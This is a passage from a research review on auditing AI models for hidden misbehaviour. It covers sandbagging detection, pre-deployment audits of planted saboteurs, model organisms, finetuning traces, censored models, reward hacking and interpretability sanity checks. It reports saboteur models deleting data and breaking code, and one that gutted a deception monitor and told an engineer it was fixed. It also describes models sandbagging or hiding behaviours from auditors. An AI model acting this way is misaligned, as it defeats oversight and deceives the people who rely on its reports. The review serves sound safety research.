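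Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. In the first phase, the team missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. These decoys had odd habits that made their transcripts look suspicious, and they also set off the deception probes. The sandbaggers' mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers.

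The trial models were a simple test with a known answer, and reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked on them. Neither method worked on the harder models, a pattern Christiano had conceded was possible. The trial alone would have given much too favourable an impression of these methods.

Training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration from the test, every sandbagger performed at its full ability. But some harmless models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, and regard detecting it as a harder problem. They also warn that a password may be easier to train away than a goal the model developed by itself.

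Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbaggers. The models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, while AuditBench models that don't sandbag falsely reported sandbagging in 15.8% of theirs. The adapter gave a useful signal where other methods had found little, but the descriptions didn't match what the red team had planted.

### A developer tests its own audit

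Anthropic audits new models before release, partly to find out whether they would sabotage the company's own work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were harmless. The other three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not been trained to hide it from auditors. In one conversation, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a monitoring program that kept crashing. The program checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so the program would no longer detect anything, and told the engineer that the problem was fixed.

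An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company at over 97% for each saboteur and under 50% for each harmless model.

The agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged nearly all the conversations in which the other two misbehaved, but this evidence did not show up in the overall summary. A few terrible cases can barely change an average. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations scored 10 instead of 1 on a ten-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.09. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

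These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so they were close to the easiest case for such an audit. The agent's failure to report two of them is a strong reason not to rely on its summaries alone. The failure is partly excusable because even the harmless variants behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have stood out if the harmless variants had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5.

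The success of the human and the agent together suggests only that the audit would probably catch a model that at least sometimes sabotages the company openly. A saboteur might instead do slightly poor work that looks like honest mistakes, or behave well whenever it suspects a test. To catch the poor work, an auditor might have to measure the model's average performance over many tasks, because no single conversation would prove sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively.

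## Does finding a planted behaviour show that a natural one would be found?

Treutlein and colleagues trained the saboteur models in their test specifically to sabotage. A behaviour that nobody planted would come from ordinary training, as one effect among thousands. Success on planted behaviours therefore reliably predicts success on natural ones only if planting doesn't make a behaviour much easier to find, and there is evidence that it often does.

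### A trace on unrelated text

Researchers usually plant a behaviour with narrow training, in which much or all of the data is about that behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Their method needs a copy of the model from before the training. It has five steps:

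1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of random web text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens of each passage.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average difference into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat whatever it is given.
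4. Steer the trained model with the average difference while it answers 20 ordinary requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.
5. Give the words and the answers to an AI agent, which may also send a few prompts to both models, and ask it what the training was for.

One of the models was trained only on number sequences, which gave it a strong preference for cats. The words from step 3 included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

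The researchers tested 33 models with planted behaviours and graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or higher | Grade of 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to name the topic, so the trace revealed the subject of the training far more often than the details.

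Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always leaning towards cakes, and nothing in the training discourages this on other subjects. To test the idea, they removed the trace and measured how well the model predicted text. Write δ for the average difference, h₀ for the original model's activation at some point in a text, and h₁ for the trained model's. They replaced h₁ with

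Ph₀ + (I − P)h₁, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ. The trained model therefore gets the original model's value in that one direction and keeps its own values in all the others. All three models then predicted their training documents worse. Two also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the trace is overfitting. Replacing almost any direction disrupted the third model, so its result for web text was unclear.

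More varied training data should then weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added web text. Adding even 4,000 web documents made the trace much less readable, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the Llama model, however, the false belief also weakened, which may partly explain why the trace faded.

Behaviours from ordinary training probably resemble the diluted case. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *narrow finetuning is different* that frontier companies train on the internet and then on a diverse mixture of data and tasks. If one example in a thousand encourages flattery, a constant lean towards flattery would make the model worse at the other 999. Training therefore favours flattery only where it fits, and a tool that looks for a constant lean may find nothing. Minder and colleagues' own results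 support this, since training a model to chat, which uses broad data, left little or no readable trace.

### The same quirk, planted in different ways

Diluting the data may hide a behaviour from only one tool. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the tool lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most during training. It then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. This worked better than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much web text as planted material.

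Kocher and colleagues also applied the method to the open copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had been trained to hide its 52 habits. The top tokens included "chocolate", "atomic", "calcium" and "Kotlin" (a programming language). With the list of habits to refer to, they could match tokens to at least a third of the 52. An auditor without the list would still have to work out from a token like "atomic" that the model tends to give the atomic number of any element it mentions.

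In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in seven different ways. They gave each model, which had about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often.

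The most realistic way they planted a quirk was to repeat a stage of the developer's own training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with some of the data changed to favour the quirk. They also made "student" models by training a clean model to imitate the answers of a quirky model from a different family. An investigator then used activation oracles to try to identify each quirk.

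| How the model acquired the quirk | Success in identifying it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over the methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of the developer's own training stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating a quirky model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model that learned the quirk from answer pairs after its normal training | 6.0% |

This is the closest available comparison between artificial and realistic training for behaviours of equal strength. It suggests that a success rate of four in ten on typical planted models could correspond to about one in ten on models that acquired the same behaviour more naturally. The exact ratio may not hold far beyond these small models and harmless quirks. The investigator also had the advantage of tools that could compare each model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have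 no obvious counterpart for such a comparison.

Their results on dilution conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the success rate of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and barely changed it in four. One possible reason for the conflict is that they kept the strength of the quirk constant, whereas in the earlier experiment dilution sometimes weakened the belief as well as the trace.

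### Leaks and damage

Some models reveal their planted behaviour in the text they write. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined the smaller AuditBench models that had been trained on invented documents. Without any system prompt, 15.2% of their 18,584 responses mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% came after prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those described the planted behaviour as if it were a documented fact. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model cited PRISM-4's habit of mixing analysis with personal praise.

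A group of independent researchers replied that their tool exploits such leaks. It collects many of a model's responses and picks out those to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. An auditor using this tool found 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because a future deceptive model would not leak its training documents.

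But planting can also make a behaviour harder to read. *How to train your model organism* describes models that learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. They had been trained only on one-word answers, and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more its rule tended to show up in the logit lens, a tool that converts a middle layer's activations directly into predicted words. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

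This seems to contradict the finding that realistic training hides a quirk, but the two results mostly concern different tools. The logit lens was an exception in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments too, revealing the Italian food quirk fairly well in the model with the most realistic training. How much easier planted behaviours are to find may therefore depend on the tool.

### Does a model believe what researchers plant?

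Narrow training might also produce a shallow imitation of a belief, which an auditor could break more easily than a real one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, using false facts of varying plausibility. They trained models on 40,000 invented documents about each fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They checked whether a model used the fact in related tasks, defended it under pressure, and represented it internally as true.

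One model learned that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also told models that their recent training had taught them something false and that they should answer from common sense, and had another model argue with them over four turns. Most of the planted beliefs survived, and the main exceptions were those that contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

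Standard probes also classified most of the planted facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by planting 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, and adding 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one. This probe recognised most of the planted falsehoods as false, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about slightly earlier events.

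A plausible planted belief can therefore be a good substitute for a natural one, at least by these measures. Many behaviours in auditing tests are less plausible, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Even when a probe can pick out a planted fact, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. The probe may have detected words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

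### Behaviour that nobody planted for a test

Developers often release new versions of a model without fully explaining what has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding the differences from the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the descriptions are grouped and summarised. The specialised method passes the answers through another model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one version's answers. The two methods were about equally accurate, and the simple one described the differences in more general terms.

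Both found that a model with planted misalignment gave risky financial advice, but neither found that another model assumed its user was a woman. In the second model, they detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so a method that reads only answers could not detect it.

Kempf and colleagues then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables. A count confirmed this: tables appeared in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% of the older version's. Nobody had planted or documented this difference, but it was an obvious one. There is also no complete list of differences between the versions, so we can't tell how many the methods missed.

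The best natural test of concealment so far uses Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They took more than 1,500 correct facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another. The censored models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had evidently learned at least some of the facts.

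Several techniques that work on planted secrets also worked here, but one of the best failed badly.

| Technique | AuditBench, with a helper model | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text outside any conversation | Best tool (58.0% of runs) | Among the best |
| Writing the user's next message | Second best (53.2%) | Less honest than ordinary answers |
| Prefilling the model's answer | Third best (51.6%) | Revealed more facts |

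When Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two main censored models, wrote the user's message, it usually also answered it, and the answer was still censored. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped little across AuditBench, didn't clearly help here either.

Training on general examples of honesty worked especially well on the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, it raised the share of facts revealed from 26% to 73%. The examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must already have been stored in the model. Asking a censored model to judge its own answer, as if another model had written it, detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

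These percentages aren't comparable with AuditBench's. An AuditBench agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas Casademunt and colleagues already knew which topics the models censored and chose questions that the models often answered falsely. Their results are good evidence that some techniques can extract a natural secret once an auditor knows where to look, but not that an auditor would have thought to ask about Tiananmen Square. The developers also trained the censorship deliberately, so it is natural only in the sense that they didn't plant it for a test.

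Reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward, comes closer to misbehaviour that nobody intended. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that looked for it in versions of a model saved during training. In three successful cases, the agent surveyed many versions, picked out a suspicious pattern, and narrowed down when it first appeared. In a fourth, it compared only the first and last versions, which can show that reward hacking exists but not when it began. The successes mainly involved visible shortcuts, such as particular words or templates, and may not carry over to subtler exploitation. An auditor with only the finished model can't use this strategy.

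Anthropic's audits before release also had at least one important miss, as they did not detect misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. One miss isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but it is a reason not to treat the success with planted saboteurs as the detection rate for natural misalignment.

### The case for planted behaviours

Planted behaviours still have the advantage that researchers can count what a tool misses. A natural behaviour can be used in a test only after someone has noticed it, so any collection of natural cases will contain too many that are easy to notice. A tool could do well on all of them and still miss most natural behaviours. Natural examples of deception, in particular, rarely come with reliable labels.

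Researchers can also vary a planted behaviour while holding other things constant. Szablewski and colleagues could measure the effect of the training method only because they had planted the same quirk many times. They recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways, including students that learned by imitation, which are cheap to make and hard to read. *How to train your model organism* proposes adjusting the strength of the planting afterwards by averaging the model's weights before and after training:

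W = (1 − *q*)W₀ + *q*W₁

Setting *q* = 1 gives the planted behaviour its full strength, and setting *q* = 0 restores the original model. A value in between may keep most of the behaviour while undoing some of the damage.

Arcadia Alignment distinguishes severe test models, which show a behaviour strongly and reliably, from natural ones. Severe models are useful for testing safeguards, because a safeguard that works near the worst case should also work in milder ones. But the hardest behaviours to detect are those that rarely show, so a model that flatters everyone is an easy test for a detection tool, even though its flattery is severe.

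A tool's failure on an easy case is still evidence against it. If planting usually makes a behaviour easier to find, a tool's success rate on planted behaviours is better read as an upper limit on its success rate with natural ones than as a prediction of it. This applies best to models in which planting left a strong trace and which weren't trained to be secretive. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess because future models might hide misalignment competently. An accidental bias would not have come with such training, so a tool that fails on AuditBench's most secretive models might still find it.

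## When is the test at fault rather than the method?

A failed test can also mislead because it measures something its designers didn't intend, its cases have no single right answer, or such cases would rarely come up in real use.

### Scrambled image classifiers

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Researchers usually can't check these maps against a right answer, because they don't know which pixels a trained classifier relied on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that requires knowing only that the map should change if the classifier's weights change completely.

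They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. The simplest maps, which use the gradient to measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's output, changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets some negative values to zero during the calculation, produces cleaner pictures, but its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

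The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods like guided backpropagation can't help with tasks that depend on what a model has learned, such as finding its faults.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that this result depends on the choice of pictures. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained classifier highlights the digit, but a correct map for a random network might too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method works perfectly.

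They designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A classifier that has learned this task should rely on the espresso, while a random network should not depend on one photograph more than the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained classifier and both photographs for the random network. The gradient maps did the same, so both methods passed.

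One such case refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but it doesn't show that the method is as sensitive as the gradient on ordinary pictures. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for finding the model's faults. But they suspect that a carefully designed version of the test would be too easy to pass, and so couldn't separate good methods from mediocre ones.

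Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the results with a different test. They covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and checked whether the highlighted parts affected the classifier's output the most. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods. One reason for the disagreement is the formula that measures how similar two maps are, which includes the factor

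(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C).

Here σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance, and C is a constant. The factor is 1 for identical maps. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero if C is small. This is an excellent result on the randomisation test, although the maps contain no information. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass the test.

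Binder and colleagues also point out that when only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still filter out the same parts of the picture, such as the surface of a lake, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. This can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when all the layers were random, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection might.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

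Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which auditors use to break a network's activations down into features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and the feature was scored by how well the model could then use that description to predict where else it would be active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They fell almost to chance when the researchers instead gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred.

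A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so these results don't necessarily show that sparse autoencoders find meaning where there is none. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the paper, one reply points out that many features of random networks respond to a single word, which makes them very easy to describe and predict. Another cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which a random one-layer model had features for words such as "span" and "file", but most of its other features made little sense.

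Heap and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. Features from random models tended to respond to fewer different words, and features became less tied to particular words in later layers only in the trained models. The researchers blame the scores, because a feature can be easy to describe without being something the network learned. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

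A method can also pass this kind of check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in a model's individual dimensions. On random versions of three models, its unsupervised search produced only one candidate feature, which grouped unrelated words such as "widely" and "itched".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations. TopK's success shows that the features could be found, so the test doesn't explain why the other three failed.

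In a more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other methods recovered 7 to 9%. The rarest features were active in only about three of every million examples, so nobody should expect a method to find them all, which makes the failure harder to interpret.

Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a real language model, where the true features are unknown, and made the SAEs' features stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The researchers call their findings a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

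### More than one right answer

Sometimes the data doesn't determine which features are the right ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but a sizeable group reappeared in almost none. Even so, the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the space of possible activations.

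We can describe any position in a flat field by its distances north and east or, equally well, by its distances north-east and north-west. A test that accepts only north and east would fail a method that used the other two directions. Similarly, in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the sparse autoencoders recovered the correct region but not the individual features that the researchers had put there, so a fairer test would score recovery of the region.

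*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is widespread because, for many common questions about a network, several explanations fit the same record of its computation. Reward learning has the same difficulty when several rewards fit a person's behaviour.

### A computer that simulates itself

A worse problem is that a case worked out on paper can be one that couldn't exist. Christiano ran into this while looking for a case where imitative generalisation, a proposed training method, fails. The method searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data, such as the next frame of a video. The hope is that people could then use this model to work out whether someone has tampered with the camera.

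In his story, the AI models the world as atoms, including the atoms of the computer that stores the video. It can read the video straight off the simulated computer, so it never has to learn how atoms relate to things like people and cameras. A model that people could use to predict the video would have to include all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about people and cameras would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions. A search for simple, accurate models would therefore leave those facts out, and people still couldn't tell whether the camera was showing the truth.

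Christiano then noticed that the story is impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the simulated world, so it would have to track every one of its own atoms, including those that store the simulation, and no computer has enough memory for this.

Christiano rejected this version of the story, but the method soon failed in a more realistic one. A real AI would have to reason about some parts of the world more roughly, but its concepts could still be more detailed than people's, or simply unfamiliar. Facts about people and cameras would again add complexity without improving predictions. Because the failure didn't depend on the impossible part of the story, Christiano went back to improving or replacing the method, though he acknowledged that further details might reveal another contradiction.

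His rule is that a story may be strange, but he can throw it out if it contradicts a clear assumption about reality that an alignment method might rely on. Even then, he thinks people should state the assumption and explain why it excuses the failure. This is stricter than dismissing a case as unrealistic, because a method's defender has to identify the unrealistic detail, replace it with a realistic one, and check whether the method still fails.

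A drawback of the rule is that repairs tend to make a story vaguer. Anyone can check whether a computer could simulate all its own atoms, but a claim about an AI with "unfamiliar" concepts is much harder to check. The repaired story is more plausible than the original, but harder to refute if it is wrong.

### The simplex method on a squashed cube

A case can also be possible and have a clear right answer, yet be nothing like the cases the method is used on in practice. The standard example in computer science is the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for linear programming. The goal in linear programming is to find the largest value of some quantity, such as a factory's profit, within limits on materials, labour and so on. The limits define a many-sided shape. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better corner, until no neighbouring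 corner is better.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of slightly squashed cubes on which this takes extremely long. In two dimensions, the problem is to make *x*₂ as large as possible, where *x*₁ is between 0 and 1 and

¼*x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1 − ¼*x*₁.

The four corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). The method could go straight from the first to the last, which is the best. But Bland's rule, a common rule for choosing between edges, changes *x*₁ whenever this helps, so the method visits all four corners, and *x*₂ rises from 0 to ¼, ¾ and 1. Each extra dimension doubles the number of corners. In 50 dimensions there are about 10<sup>15</sup>, and the method visits every one.

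In practice the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, and the simplex method is still an essential part of linear programming software. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, tried to explain the difference by measuring what happens when someone picks the worst possible problem and chance then changes its numbers slightly. If T(*x*) is the time that the method takes on problem *x*, they calculate

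max<sub>x</sub> E<sub>g</sub>[T(*x* + σ*g*)],

where *g* is random noise, E<sub>g</sub> is the average over that noise, and σ sets its size relative to the numbers in the problem. With no noise, this is the ordinary worst case. With a great deal of noise, it is the average over random problems, which may look nothing like real ones.

Spielman and Teng proved that with a little noise, the expected time for one version of the simplex method grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. Bad problems therefore exist, but they are so isolated that a small random change almost always leads to an easy one. The first bound was enormous, since it included the number of constraints to the power of 86. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to the order of

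σ<sup>−1/2</sup> *d*<sup>11/4</sup> log(*n*)<sup>7/4</sup>

steps for *d* variables and *n* constraints. Reducing the noise to a hundredth of its size makes this bound only ten times larger.

This may not be the real reason why the method is fast. Bach, Black and colleagues point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) that more than 99.9% of the entries in the table of constraints are zero in most practical problems. The noise in the theorem makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the entries that weren't already zero, the squashed cube can still take exponentially many steps under Bland's rule, because the fraction doesn't have to be exactly ¼ or the same everywhere.

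Bach and colleagues look for the explanation in the software instead. Commercial and open-source programs allow tiny violations of the constraints and slightly adjust the limits, which textbook descriptions usually leave out. Given these features and some assumptions about how users scale their problems, the researchers proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average. A failure on paper may therefore come from a simplified description of a method rather than the version people use.

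### Twenty-one pigeons

The pigeonhole problem is a more striking example because it is small as well as simple. A program has to show that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20. Written in logic, the problem has 420 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. It has 21 statements that a particular pigeon is in some hole, and 4,200 that two particular pigeons are not both in a particular hole.

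Most modern programs for solving logical formulas rely on resolution, a rule that combines two statements into a new one, such as deriving "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that the problem is about counting, which is awkward to express in the logical language these programs use. In the experiments in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), Kissat, a modern solver, still took exponentially longer as the number of pigeons grew.

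Yet Buss (2018) notes in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* that solvers of this kind almost routinely handle practical formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. It would have been a serious mistake to distrust a solver for checking computer chips because it fails the pigeonhole problem with 21 pigeons. That problem is simple for people because they can count, but it is one of the hardest of its size for a solver that can't.

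The failure still identifies a missing ability, which is introducing new variables. A system called extended resolution adds this ability, and the proof's length then grows only with about the fourth power of the number of holes. So a failure on a simple case can reveal what a method lacks even when it is a poor guide to how often that matters.

### Would an AI look for the bad cases?

The comparison with solvers supports the view that alignment researchers worry too much about the worst case. Malik and Zhang (2009) attribute the solvers' success to the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances", meaning that nobody designs practical problems, such as timetabling a factory, to make a solver fail.

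An AI that searches for highly rated plans can end up choosing one that involves tampering, even if such plans are rare. Suppose one plan in a million tampers with the camera, and the raters prefer the resulting video to any untampered video. A plan picked at random would almost certainly be harmless. But if the AI compares ten million independent plans and carries out the one with the highest rating, there is a 99.995% chance that at least one of them involves tampering and that the AI chooses such a plan. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. The robot arm that learned to spin is a real example.

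Smoothed analysis offers little reassurance here, because it assumes that the noise is added after somebody has chosen the problem. An AI that compares plans in the actual world chooses after the noise is already present, so it can pick whatever bad cases remain.

Christiano's test cases also include predictors that work internally in unusual ways, but there is less reason to expect anything to select for them. Training favours accurate predictors, whether or not their concepts are easy to translate into human ones. A method that fails only on a peculiar predictor may therefore be more like a solver that fails on pigeonhole problems. This would change if a model were already trying to mislead its auditors, since it would then have a reason to make itself hard to interpret.

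Christiano includes such predictors because he is uncertain what future networks will learn, and this reason applies even without an adversary. It is a good reason for caution while people know little about how networks reason. It becomes weaker as people learn more, just as Bach and colleagues could replace an assumption about random noise with facts about real software.

Many people tell Christiano that his standard is impossible to meet, since any method will surely fail under some conditions. He agrees that this is one of the biggest concerns about his approach. He replies that theoretical problems often turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a reason people can understand, and that knowing the reason would also be valuable. He also thinks there may be a 50% chance that theory produces no big insights and only experiments matter, so he wants researchers to work on theory and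 experiments at the same time.

Insisting on a worst-case guarantee would have been a poor way to choose linear programming software in 1979, but looking for one led to better software. That year Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method never needs more than polynomial time. Anyone who chose algorithms by their worst case would have switched to it from the simplex method, but according to Spielman and Teng it has never been competitive in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced an interior-point method with the same kind of guarantee, and variations of it are as fast as the simplex method and sometimes faster.

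Solvers also do little harm when they fail, because the user notices the delay and can stop the solver or try another program. A dishonest reporter answers as quickly as an honest one, and people may be unable to check the answer. A failure rate acceptable in a solver could therefore be far too high in a reporter, especially one that has to judge millions of plans from a search. The same reporter might still be useful if people wrote the plans themselves and only a few needed checking.

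## When does a method need abilities that the simple case lacks?

Some alignment methods leave part of the work to the model. In self-critique, the model looks for faults in its own answer. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Other methods give the model written principles to follow, or ask it to report on its internal states. When a small model fails at one of these, the method may be bad, or the model may lack the abilities the method needs. Anyone who blames the failure on the model should be able to show that the method starts to work as models become more capable.

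### Avoiding stereotypes on request

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) showed this for a very simple method, asking a model not to be biased. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, they gave models questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable booking a cab by phone. The question doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is "can't be determined". In a second version they asked the models not to rely on stereotypes, and in a third they also had them think first about how to avoid stereotypes.

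Ganguli and colleagues tested eight sizes of model, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Without the instruction, larger models were more biased. The ability to correct this on request appeared at 22 billion parameters. At 175 billion, the instruction and the thinking step together reduced the bias score by 84%. The researchers think a model must be able to follow instructions and understand concepts such as stereotyping to do this. An earlier team found that ethical advice didn't help a model with 345 million parameters, but that result was a poor guide to how the same kind of advice would affect a model 500 times larger.

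The threshold of 22 billion parameters depended partly on how developers trained their models at the time, not only on the models' size. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. The two smallest couldn't give an answer in the right format, and the instruction made a model with 1 billion parameters worse. But it helped a model with 3.8 billion parameters that had gone through safety training. On questions about stereotypes, this model did better than Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

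More ability didn't always lead to better behaviour. When Liu and colleagues asked for a biased answer, the 70-billion-parameter model became more biased on every task. Ganguli and colleagues found that their largest model could overcorrect. On a question about admitting students to a law course, it discriminated against Black students by 3% without the instruction, and in their favour by 7% with both the instruction and the thinking step.

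### Finding faults in its own work

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write summaries and to criticise them. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to find. Larger models could also use the criticisms to improve their summaries, while small models showed no improvement.

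Testing only the small models would have been misleading about this use of self-critique. However, the researchers also compared models' ability to recognise a flawed answer with their ability to explain the flaw. They found no clear trend of explanation catching up with recognition as models grew, so larger models may still have relevant knowledge that they don't express. For anyone who wants a model to report what it knows, this gap matters more than the quality of the criticisms.

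### Reporting an injected thought

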